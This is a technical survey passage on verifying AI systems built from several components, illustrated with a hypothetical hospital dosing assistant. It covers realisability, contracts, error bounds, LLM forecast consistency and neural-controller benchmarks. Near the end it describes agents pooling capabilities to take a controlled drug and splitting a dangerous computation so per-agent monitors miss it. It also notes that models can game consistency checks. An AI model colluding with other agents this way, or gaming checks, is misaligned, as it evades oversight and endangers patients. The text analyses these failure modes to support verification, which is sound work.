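A satisfiability solver looks for any situation and output that together meet both requirements. It could return the top row with no dose and correctly report that the requirements are consistent, but the hospital would learn very little from a run in which nothing happens. A realisability checker has to find a permitted output in every row, because the ward determines the row and the assistant determines only the output. It fails on the bottom row, an emergency patient with an allergy on record, and returns that row as a counterexample.

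For runs that last many steps, the two definitions are:

satisfiable: ∃ inputs ∃ outputs such that every requirement holds

realisable: ∃ strategy such that, ∀ inputs, every requirement holds

A strategy is a rule that chooses each output from the inputs received so far. This restriction matters when a requirement refers to the future, as in "the assistant prepares a syringe at 9:00 if and only if the doctor confirms the order at 9:05". Whatever the doctor does, one of the two choices at 9:00 satisfies the requirement. But no system can guarantee it, because the choice at 9:00 can't depend on what the doctor does at 9:05.

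Requirements can also conflict over time even if they never contradict each other at any single moment. Suppose every emergency request must get a dose in the same minute or the next, and two doses for one patient must be at least four minutes apart. A realisability checker can work backwards from failure. If a request arrives one or two minutes after a dose, both permitted times for the new dose are too early, so the checker marks those states as losing. Every state with a waiting request is also losing, because the request requires a dose and another request can arrive a minute after it. The starting state is losing too, because a request can arrive immediately. The requirements are therefore unrealisable, and the checker can return the inputs that defeat every strategy, which are one request and then another in the minute after the first dose.

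The designers can change the requirements or add an assumption about the environment. If emergency requests for one patient are always at least four minutes apart, the assistant can answer each immediately and the requirements become realisable. But an assumption can also hide a conflict. If the designers assume that emergency patients never have an allergy on record, the checker will accept the original two requirements, but the hospital will still admit patients with recorded allergies. It is better to change the second requirement so that an emergency request gets either a dose or an immediate call to a doctor.

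### A conflict found with NASA's requirements tool

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains that NASA Ames developed the tool and that it translates each sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or before something else. FRET can then use Kind 2, a solver-based program, to check whether the requirements are realisable.

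Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, applied FRET to a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended up with 117 distinct formal ones. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever ambiguity or risk is present. Another requires it, whenever a spoken command is incomplete, to use several modes of communication before confirming. These two conflict when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, because the robot cannot confirm immediately if it must first use several modes of communication. A third requirement, about background noise, conflicts with immediate confirmation in the same way. A satisfiability solver would not have found these conflicts, because a run with only clear, complete commands in a quiet room satisfies all three requirements.

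The researchers propose replacing the immediate confirmation with a requirement to use several modes first. They ran the check again after this change but do not report the result. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new conflict elsewhere.

Most of the other failures were less informative. Among the safety requirements, Kind 2 found four groups that were unrealisable at the first time point, timed out on two groups and crashed on another. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the failures at the first time point to missing assumptions about how the robot starts, which suggests an incomplete specification more than a real contradiction. They also checked each category of requirements separately, so they could have missed a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement. Two of the requirements in the conflict apply only "with probability > 0.9", and the checker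 ignores such probabilities. Ignoring them makes no difference here, because a robot that confirms immediately never uses another mode first, but it could produce false conflicts in other cases.

### Interfaces that agree on types, units and meaning

Two components can each satisfy their own requirements and still interpret the same number differently. Suppose the dosing assistant's checker takes concentrations in micrograms per millilitre and stores the patient's 5 mg limit as 5,000 micrograms. The label reader outputs 10, meaning 10 milligrams per millilitre. The planner orders 5 ml, and the checker multiplies 5 by 10, compares 50 with 5,000 and passes the order. The patient receives 50 mg, ten times the limit. Both components work as intended, and a check of data types would miss the error because both use ordinary numbers.

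Engineers can prevent this error by making the unit part of the type, which some programming languages support directly. The compiler then works out that millilitres times milligrams per millilitre gives milligrams, and rejects a comparison with a limit in micrograms until someone adds a conversion. This check covers every possible run because it depends on the program's text, not on the values.

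Agreement on meaning is harder to check. Suppose the record stores a patient's actual weight, 120 kg, but the dosing rule was written for the patient's ideal body weight, 70 kg. At 0.1 mg per kilogram, the rule gives a dose of 12 mg instead of 7 mg. Both weights are in kilograms, so the unit check passes. The designers could give the two weights different types, but only if someone has noticed that they are different quantities.

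According to *Monitoring ROS2*, FRET exports the data types of its requirements' variables along with the formulas, so engineers can compare those types with the ones in the program. A type such as "real number" would accept either of the two weights.

Language models add another source of mismatch because they write the values they pass on as text. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, describe an agent that receives a task from another agent and formats the parameters incorrectly for an outside tool, so the work stops. In a hospital, continuing with a wrong value could be worse. A program can reject a volume that is not a number, but it will accept a number in the wrong unit.

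### Conditions on shared data

Components may agree on what a value means and still leave their shared data in a contradictory state. Allegrini and colleagues give the example of a reporting agent that queries a database before another agent has confirmed that the data is available, and so writes its report from incomplete data. To rule out such cases, designers state an invariant for the data and prove that every step of every component preserves it.

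What counts as one step matters. Suppose the patient record contains a list of today's doses and a running total, and the invariant is that the total equals the sum of the list. The total is 4 mg when the assistant releases two orders at almost the same time, one for 2 mg and one for 3 mg. Both release processes read the total as 4 mg before either updates it. One adds its dose to the list and writes 6 mg as the new total, then the other adds its dose and writes 7 mg. The list now sums to 9 mg but the total is 7 mg, so the checker could allow 2 mg more than the daily limit.

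If the designers treat each release as a single step, they can prove the invariant, because 4 + 2 + 3 is 9 in either order. The proof is correct but applies only to a system in which releases never overlap. If they model reading and writing as separate steps, the proof fails, and a model checker can find the bad sequence by trying the possible orders. They can then change the program so that nothing else can access the total during a release.

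A proof by induction can also fail when the invariant is true. Suppose the designers want to show that every released order has the checker's approval, and the release step sends out orders from a queue. The induction has to cover every state in which the invariant holds, including states where an order in the queue lacks approval. Releasing that order would break the invariant, so the proof fails, even though the real system may never put such an order in the queue. The designers have to add a second condition, that every order in the queue has approval, and prove the two together. Finding these extra conditions is often the hardest part of the proof.

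### Answers that agree across related questions

Each check described so far applies to a single run, so one run that exceeds the daily limit is enough to show a violation. Suppose instead that the planner recommends 6 mg for a child who weighs 20 kg and, in another run, 5 mg for an otherwise identical child who weighs 25 kg. Each recommendation may be acceptable on its own, but a heavier child should not get a smaller dose of this drug, so finding the problem requires comparing the two runs.

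Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of runs, as opposed to a single run, a hyperproperty. Monotonicity is one example. If f(w) is the dose for weight w, then for every pair of weights

w₁ ≤ w₂ ⇒ f(w₁) ≤ f(w₂)

Another coherence condition is that if p(A) is the probability a model assigns to a statement A, its answers about A and not A in two runs must satisfy p(A) + p(not A) = 1.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put such rules into a general form:

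P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If relation P holds between the questions, relation Q must hold between the correct answers. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the check does not show which. The check does not require knowing the correct answers, so it also works for forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

To prove a rule about two runs, engineers can combine two copies of the system into one larger system. Monotonicity then becomes a property of a single run of the combined system, which a neural network verifier can try to prove for all inputs, although the network it must analyze is twice as large. Local robustness doesn't need the second copy, because it compares every input with one fixed reference input whose output is already known. For large language models, researchers currently have to test selected groups of questions, which can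 reveal inconsistencies but can't prove that there are none.

### A sure loss from inconsistent probabilities

Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.7 to "this patient will react badly to the drug" and 0.5 to "this patient will not react badly". The usual way to measure how incoherent these probabilities are is to imagine a bettor who accepts them as prices and buys one contract on each statement. Each contract pays 1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise.

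| Contract | The patient reacts badly | The patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Will react badly", bought for 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| "Will not react badly", bought for 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The bettor loses 0.2 per unit staked on each side, whatever happens to the patient. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would lose by selling both contracts instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

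Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which states that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. They measure incoherence by the largest profit that someone betting against the probabilities can guarantee:

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 otherwise. Because the stakes on all the events together may not exceed 1, the guaranteed profit in the patient's case is 0.1, not 0.2. This profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any one probability. In this case, changing 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.4 restores coherence,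 and no smaller change would.

The measure also covers relations among many events. In one of the worst cases Andrews and Sarkar found, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.40 to a small fall in a share's price, 0.38 to a small rise, and 0.82 to a change in the range that covers both. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.78.

### How consistent are language models?

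Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, that means the probabilities given for a question and its opposite add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. They also tried prompting the models to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the negation prompt |
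|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt nearly eliminated strong violations of negation but did not help with the other two checks. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

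Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules, including ones for "and", "or" and conditional probability, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They counted a failure if the violation was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of question pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs based on news articles. It did better on the rule that an event cannot be more probable than its consequence, failing in 27% and 18% of cases respectively.

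Newer models still have this problem. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on share price forecasts for 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, with each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

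In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant note such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to a question made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and some notes increased incoherence about tenfold. Randomness explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

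Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which tested three models on 30 groups of related questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers to more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B's answers allowed a Dutch book in only one of the 30 groups.

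Whether conflicting answers from separate chats count as contradictions is debatable. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls create separate contexts, so the axioms of probability alone do not force the answers to agree. A defender could say that the model is coherent within each conversation, which is all anyone promised. For a system of several components, this defence works only if the system never combines the answers. If the dosing assistant calls its planner once to estimate the risk of giving a drug and again to estimate the risk of withholding it, and then combines the two figures, the hospital needs them to be consistent. A claim of consistent output should therefore state which calls it covers.

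It should also state how the designers obtain a probability from the model. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two systems on 160 items, 60 of them questions about medical research. For each of an item's three possible labels, they asked whether the label applied and, separately, whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

| System and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum |
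|---|---|---|
| Jev, which outputs a probability directly | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, from the probabilities of its next word | 0.293 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as a number it writes | 0.122 | 1.05 |

The two methods make the same Qwen model err in opposite directions. With next-word probabilities, it gave both the statement and its negation less than 0.5 in 196 of the 480 pairs, so a program with a 0.5 threshold would reject both. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities for such decisions, did much better, but its error was still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. The researchers did not test how much neutral rewording changes the answers, so part of the error may come from rewording in general and not from negation.

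Designers can avoid some of these contradictions with ordinary code. If the assistant obtains only the probability that a patient will react badly and subtracts it from 1 to get the probability that the patient won't, the two always add up to 1, and an engineer can prove this by reading one line of the program. The program can also compute the dose from the patient's weight with a formula that never gives a lower dose for a higher weight. Such proofs cover only the relations that the designers thought to build in.

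### A coherent system can be consistently wrong

A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues, including negation. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The predictions are absurd but coherent, and no set of bets can guarantee a profit against the forecaster.

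In practice, more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues also found a correlation, but its strength depended heavily on the check. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the rule for conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions from news articles, where models that violated the rule more tended to make better forecasts. Part of the correlation probably exists because stronger models do better at most things.

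Making a model more coherent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. The adjusted answers were more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. They warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to pass them without learning anything about the world.

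The dosing assistant could fail in this way too. Suppose its label reader makes the tenfold misreading described earlier and stores the wrong concentration in the patient record. The requirements are realisable, the units match, every component uses the same concentration, and the planner gives compatible answers however the doctor phrases the request. But the patient receives an overdose, and finding the error requires comparing the record with the vial.

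## When do guarantees about the parts give a guarantee about the whole?

No single tool can verify the whole dosing assistant. Neural network verifiers don't analyse the release step's code, and a model checker can't explore a network with millions of parameters. Engineers therefore try to prove a property of each part and derive a property of the whole from those results, which works only if the proofs fit together.

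### The assume-guarantee rule

A contract is a component's promise in two parts: what it assumes of its surroundings, and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for combining two components is

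⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

If M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A without assuming anything about M₁, then the two together ensure P.

For the dosing assistant, let P be the property that no released order exceeds the patient's limit L. M₁ is the checker and release step, and M₂ is the label reader with its camera. The vial's true concentration is c, and the reader outputs ĉ. Assumption A is that ĉ is never lower than c.

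1. The checker releases a volume v only if v × ĉ ≤ L.
2. If A holds, then v × c ≤ v × ĉ.
3. Therefore v × c ≤ L, which proves ⟨A, M₁, P⟩.
4. A separate proof shows that the reader never outputs too low a concentration for any photograph that the environment assumption E admits. This is ⟨true, M₂, A⟩.
5. By the rule, the combined system satisfies P, whatever volume the planner requests.

The guarantee doesn't require the reader to be correct. If it reads 1 mg/ml as 10 mg/ml, the patient may get too little of the drug, which is a different hazard, but P still holds. But the designers cannot relax A any further. If the reader could output 5 mg/ml for a vial of 10 mg/ml, the planner might request a volume that the checker calculates to be exactly at the limit, and the patient would receive twice the limit. The weakest assumption is one that excludes only the surroundings in which the component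 would violate its property. Păsăreanu and colleagues give an algorithm that computes it for finite models.

Researchers have extended contracts to components that meet them only some of the time. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a contract is a pair of formulas about a run of the system, and the framework considers the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". A run in which the assumption fails counts as satisfying the contract. If the assumption holds in only 10% of runs, and the contract is satisfied in 99% of all runs, the guarantee can still fail in one in ten of the runs where the assumption holds.

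*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that contracts are not enough if the interface between two components changes the meaning of what passes through it, for example when the reader and checker use different units.

### When two components rely on each other

The rule requires M₂ to guarantee A without relying on M₁, but components often rely on each other. Suppose the reader consults the patient record when a label is worn, and the record stores whatever the reader outputs. The designers prove two contracts:

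- If the record's concentration is right, the reader's output is right.
- If the reader's output is right, the record's concentration is right.

Two contracts can share an assumption and both be wrong. If both assume the vial holds 1 mg/ml and it holds 10 mg/ml, neither assumption holds, so neither contract is violated.

The designers can repair the argument by using induction over time. They need a starting fact, such as a pharmacist checking the first entry, and contracts that refer to particular steps:

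- The record is right at step 0.
- If the record is right at step t − 1, the reader's output is right at step t.
- If the reader's output is right at step t, the record is right at step t.

The record is then correct at every step, because each contract relies only on something already established. The argument would fail without the pharmacist's check, or if the reader and the record each relied on the other's value within the same step.

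This kind of induction also doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose the planner is guaranteed to send an order once the checker has reserved the dose, and the checker is guaranteed to reserve the dose once the planner has sent the order. Both can wait forever without violating either guarantee. There is no first step at which something goes wrong, so the designers have to prove separately that one of them acts first.

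### Certificates that are true but do not fit

Suppose a new version of the label reader outputs the concentration as a number instead of choosing from a list. A verifier has certified that altering a photograph within the stated distance changes this number by at most 0.3 mg/ml. The next component converts the concentration into a syringe setting, and engineers have verified that the setting stays acceptable when the concentration changes by up to 0.2 mg/ml.

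Both certificates are true, but they prove nothing about the two components together, because the reader's guarantee allows its output to change by 0.25 mg/ml and the second proof doesn't cover a change that large. The combination may still be safe. The reader's output might never change by more than 0.15 mg/ml in practice, or the next component might tolerate a change of 0.5 mg/ml, but nobody has proved either.

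The engineers could try to prove a tighter bound for the reader or extend the second proof to 0.3. They could also add a step that rounds to the nearest concentration the pharmacy stocks. If the pharmacy stocks only 1, 2, 5 and 10 mg/ml and the reader outputs 10 for the original photograph, any value between 9.7 and 10.3 rounds to 10, which removes the change.

Another approach is to give each component a sensitivity constant, which limits how much its output can change relative to its input. If the constants of two components f and g are 3 and 4, then

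|g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))| ≤ 4 |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 12 |x − x′|

The bound of 12 is always valid but may be far too loose. For example, if f(x) = min(3x, 3) and g(y) = max(0, 4(y − 3)), then f never outputs more than 3 and g outputs 0 unless its input exceeds 3, so the final output is always 0 and the true sensitivity is 0. Engineers would find this by analysing g only on the values f can produce. Analysing each component separately takes less computation, but it combines their worst cases even when those can't occur together.

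### Adding up failure rates

For many learned components, designers have only an estimated failure rate. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for provable statistical guarantees. They list as an open problem how guarantees about components carry over to the whole system.

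One part of this problem is easy. Suppose an order can go wrong only if the reader, planner or checker fails, and each fails on at most 1% of orders. Then

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) ≤ 3%

This holds however the failures depend on one another. If each rate is exactly 1%, the total is 3% if no two failures coincide, 2.97% if they are independent, and 1% if they always coincide. But each rate has to apply to the inputs the component receives in the assembled system. A planner that fails on 1% of neatly written test requests may fail more often on requests typed during a night shift.

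Similar reasoning applies over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) proves a rule for two periods of operation with error probabilities of at most ε and ε′. The total error probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′), provided the system ends the first period in a state that the analysis of the second covers. If the bound is 3% for each of ten such periods, it is 26% for all ten together.

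Backup components are harder to assess because their value depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous orders. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of dangerous orders get past both monitors. If they miss the same orders, 1% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. The individual miss rates therefore don't determine the joint miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below 0.01%, the designers would need about 30,000 dangerous test orders with no joint miss, compared with about 300 with no miss to show that one monitor's rate is below 1%.

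Two monitors that receive the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, and connecting them can make this worse. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes "information cascades" among language models, in which early judgments spread whether or not they are correct. If the second monitor receives the first one's verdict before giving its own, the designers have no basis for multiplying their error rates.

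Some proposed rules for combining evidence ignore this problem. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* suggests, as a conservative rule, that two models voting together should get the lower of their two robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the pair answers correctly only when both models do, and the models fail on different images, the pair fails on 60% of images and its score is 0.4. The rule needs assumptions about how the votes are combined and which images each model fails on.

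### Errors that feed back

So far, information has mostly flowed in one direction. In a closed loop, a controller's output changes the physical system, which changes the controller's next input. Suppose the hospital adds a pump that measures the drug level in a patient's blood every minute and corrects half of any deviation from the target. If x is the deviation, then after one minute it is

x′ = x − 0.5x

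Measurement errors that add at most 0.1 to the deviation each minute do little harm here, because the loop halves the deviation every minute and the accumulated error stays below 0.2. If a badly tuned controller instead made the deviation grow by 10% a minute, the same errors could produce a deviation of about 116 after 50 minutes. A certificate for the controller's response to a single measurement would not distinguish these cases.

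A verifier uses reachability analysis to prove a property of the loop. It starts with a set containing every permitted initial state, computes a set that encloses every state the system could reach after one step, and repeats this until the end of a stated period. If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period. To show that the system reaches a goal, the verifier checks that the enclosure at the required time lies entirely inside the goal region.

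Each enclosure is also computed from earlier ones, so overestimates can compound. If x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for the correction. It then gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the new deviation, whose true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. After ten steps, the true deviation is at most 0.001, but the computed bound is about 58. The verifier then reports that it can't prove safety, even though the loop works correctly.

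Better tools track how the controller's output depends on the state, or split the initial set into small pieces and analyse each separately.

### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify physical systems controlled by software. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several instances, and the tools did not all attempt the same ones.

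| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

All four tools proved that a car with a neural cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down. CORA and CROWN-Reach also proved that a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables reaches the right altitude and stays there. CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges one-hundredth as wide.

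The controllers are far smaller than the image networks that verifiers analyse in isolation. Each has at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Even so, no tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, whose controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, a speed limit that rises linearly with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the condition is nonlinear in the positions and velocities that the tools track.

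Another difficult benchmark is CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps in which the enclosure can grow. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the starting range to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, so the proof listed in the table covers less than 3% of the original set.

Several results depend more on what surrounds the controller than on the controller itself. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the controller advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. When the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it avoids a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. They also found that the system violates its specification, which covers every permitted choice,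 if the pilot always makes the worst one.

The timing of the connection matters too. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. immrax models the same network as responding continuously, and in that model the pendulum reaches the required region too late. (immrax's result for another benchmark, attitude control, is unclear, because the results table lists the property as disproved but the text describes it as verified.)

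Verification is easier for controllers trained with it in mind. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and two seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Overall progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same instances as before.

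### Steering an aircraft from camera images

All the ARCH-COMP controllers receive a few numbers that describe the state of the system. A controller that relies on camera images is much harder to verify, because the proof also has to cover how the world produces those images. Researchers have studied this problem repeatedly on an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer.

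In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for the system's failures, then used those failures to retrain the network. This eliminated several failures and improved the system's overall performance, but such a search can't show that no failures remain. Researchers who wanted a stronger guarantee replaced the camera with something simpler because, as with photographs of vials, nobody can write a formula that describes every image it might take.

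In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network to generate taxiway images from the aircraft's position, its angle, and two further numbers that vary the image's appearance. Connecting this generator to the control network produces one network with four inputs instead of 216,000. A verifier can analyse the combined network for whole ranges of positions and appearances, then follow the aircraft's movement step by step, as in any closed loop.

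To make this feasible, Katz and colleagues reduced the images to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). The proof covers only what the generator can produce, as with the generated digits in the verification competition, so they also measured how well the generator covers a set of plausible images.

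The combined network later became a benchmark in the 2025 neural network verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the verifier must show that the network's output stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. This bound is a contract for the network, so engineers could analyse the rest of the loop using only the formula and margin.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities. They divided position into five categories and angle into three, ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing, and counted how often it chose each category. When the aircraft was angled to the right, for example, the network classified it correctly in 51.6% of images, as straight in 37.7%, and as angled left in 10.7%. A probabilistic model checker then calculated how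 likely the aircraft was to stray more than 8 metres from the centreline within a given number of steps, and how likely it was to turn more than 35 degrees from the centreline's direction. For 30 steps, each calculation took about a tenth of a second or less, because the size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the network.

This method works for a network of any size, but it gives a probability instead of a proof of safety. The probability depends on the images, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume are independent samples from a fixed distribution. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within two hours. The model draws a new perception error at random at each step, whereas on a real taxiway the same shadow may cause errors for many frames in a row.

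Watson and colleagues separated the images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability of error over two periods of 20 steps each, requiring the aircraft to start in the stated position with at least 90% probability.

| Lighting in the two periods | Starts straight on the centreline | Starts near the centre |
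|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The pooled figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. The split helps only with conditions that someone has anticipated and collected images for, so a dirty lens would need its own table.

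*SAVER* (2024) uses sampled runs to study another disturbance, random noise in every pixel. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees and taxis for 100 metres. It must finish within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90% probability. The analysis needed 381 samples and found that the system did not meet this requirement.

In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided modelling the camera. They first checked that the controller keeps the aircraft within the same limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees if the network's estimates are always right. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and computed the weakest assumption, which describes exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. With three categories each for position and angle, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has seven. With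 101 position categories, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption, which took 82 seconds to compute, has 301.

The assumption also shows which errors are harmless. If the aircraft is right of the centre and angled to the right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, because all three make the controller turn left.

This analysis proves ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ for the controller and aircraft, but not ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ for the camera and network, which the researchers consider infeasible to prove. They suggest checking A while the aircraft is moving, and they computed a stricter version for this that refers only to the network's estimates, since the aircraft doesn't know its true position. In their model, an aircraft with this monitor never violates the safety properties. However, the probability that the network violates the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so the monitor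 would have to intervene on a long enough taxiway. The proof then depends on having a safe response, such as stopping.

### Safe parts that combine unsafely

Software engineers have long known that components can pass their own tests and still cause harm in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces the study of this problem to research from the 1990s and 2000s on incompatible software features, and argues that the problem also affects the programs that surround language models. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 optional components have over a million possible configurations.

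Several papers from 2026 state the problem as a theorem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers agents whose capabilities can combine to produce new ones. Suppose one hospital agent can open the drug cabinet and another has the authorisation codes. Neither can take out a controlled drug alone, but together they can. The paper states that the smallest such case needs three capabilities, here the two that the agents start with and the forbidden one that requires both. It concludes that better component design can't fix the problem.

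The theorem shows only that agents that can't do harm alone may still be able to do harm as a group. It doesn't rule out contracts, which state how a component behaves alongside others. If the designers prove that, whatever messages it receives, the second agent never reveals a code or uses one for another agent, then the two agents can't combine their capabilities.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result about certifying agents one at a time. In an example with four agents, α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂, an α and a β are dangerous together if and only if their numbers match. A regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both are on the list. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, all four must be on the list. But α₁ and β₁ are dangerous together, so no such list exists. The regulator could exclude every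 β, which would rule out dangerous pairs of this kind but also reject safe ones.

The paper also considers agents that each perform one harmless step of a dangerous computation. Its example uses machines that double a number and add an odd constant. If one machine computes 2x + 1 and passes its output to another that computes 2x + 3, the result is 4x + 5, which no machine of this type can compute alone. A monitor that reads every agent's context could follow the whole chain. The hospital could install one if it ran all the agents, but the agents will often belong to different organisations, each with its own safety checks and no access to the others' data.

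## What can be proved about systems built around language models?

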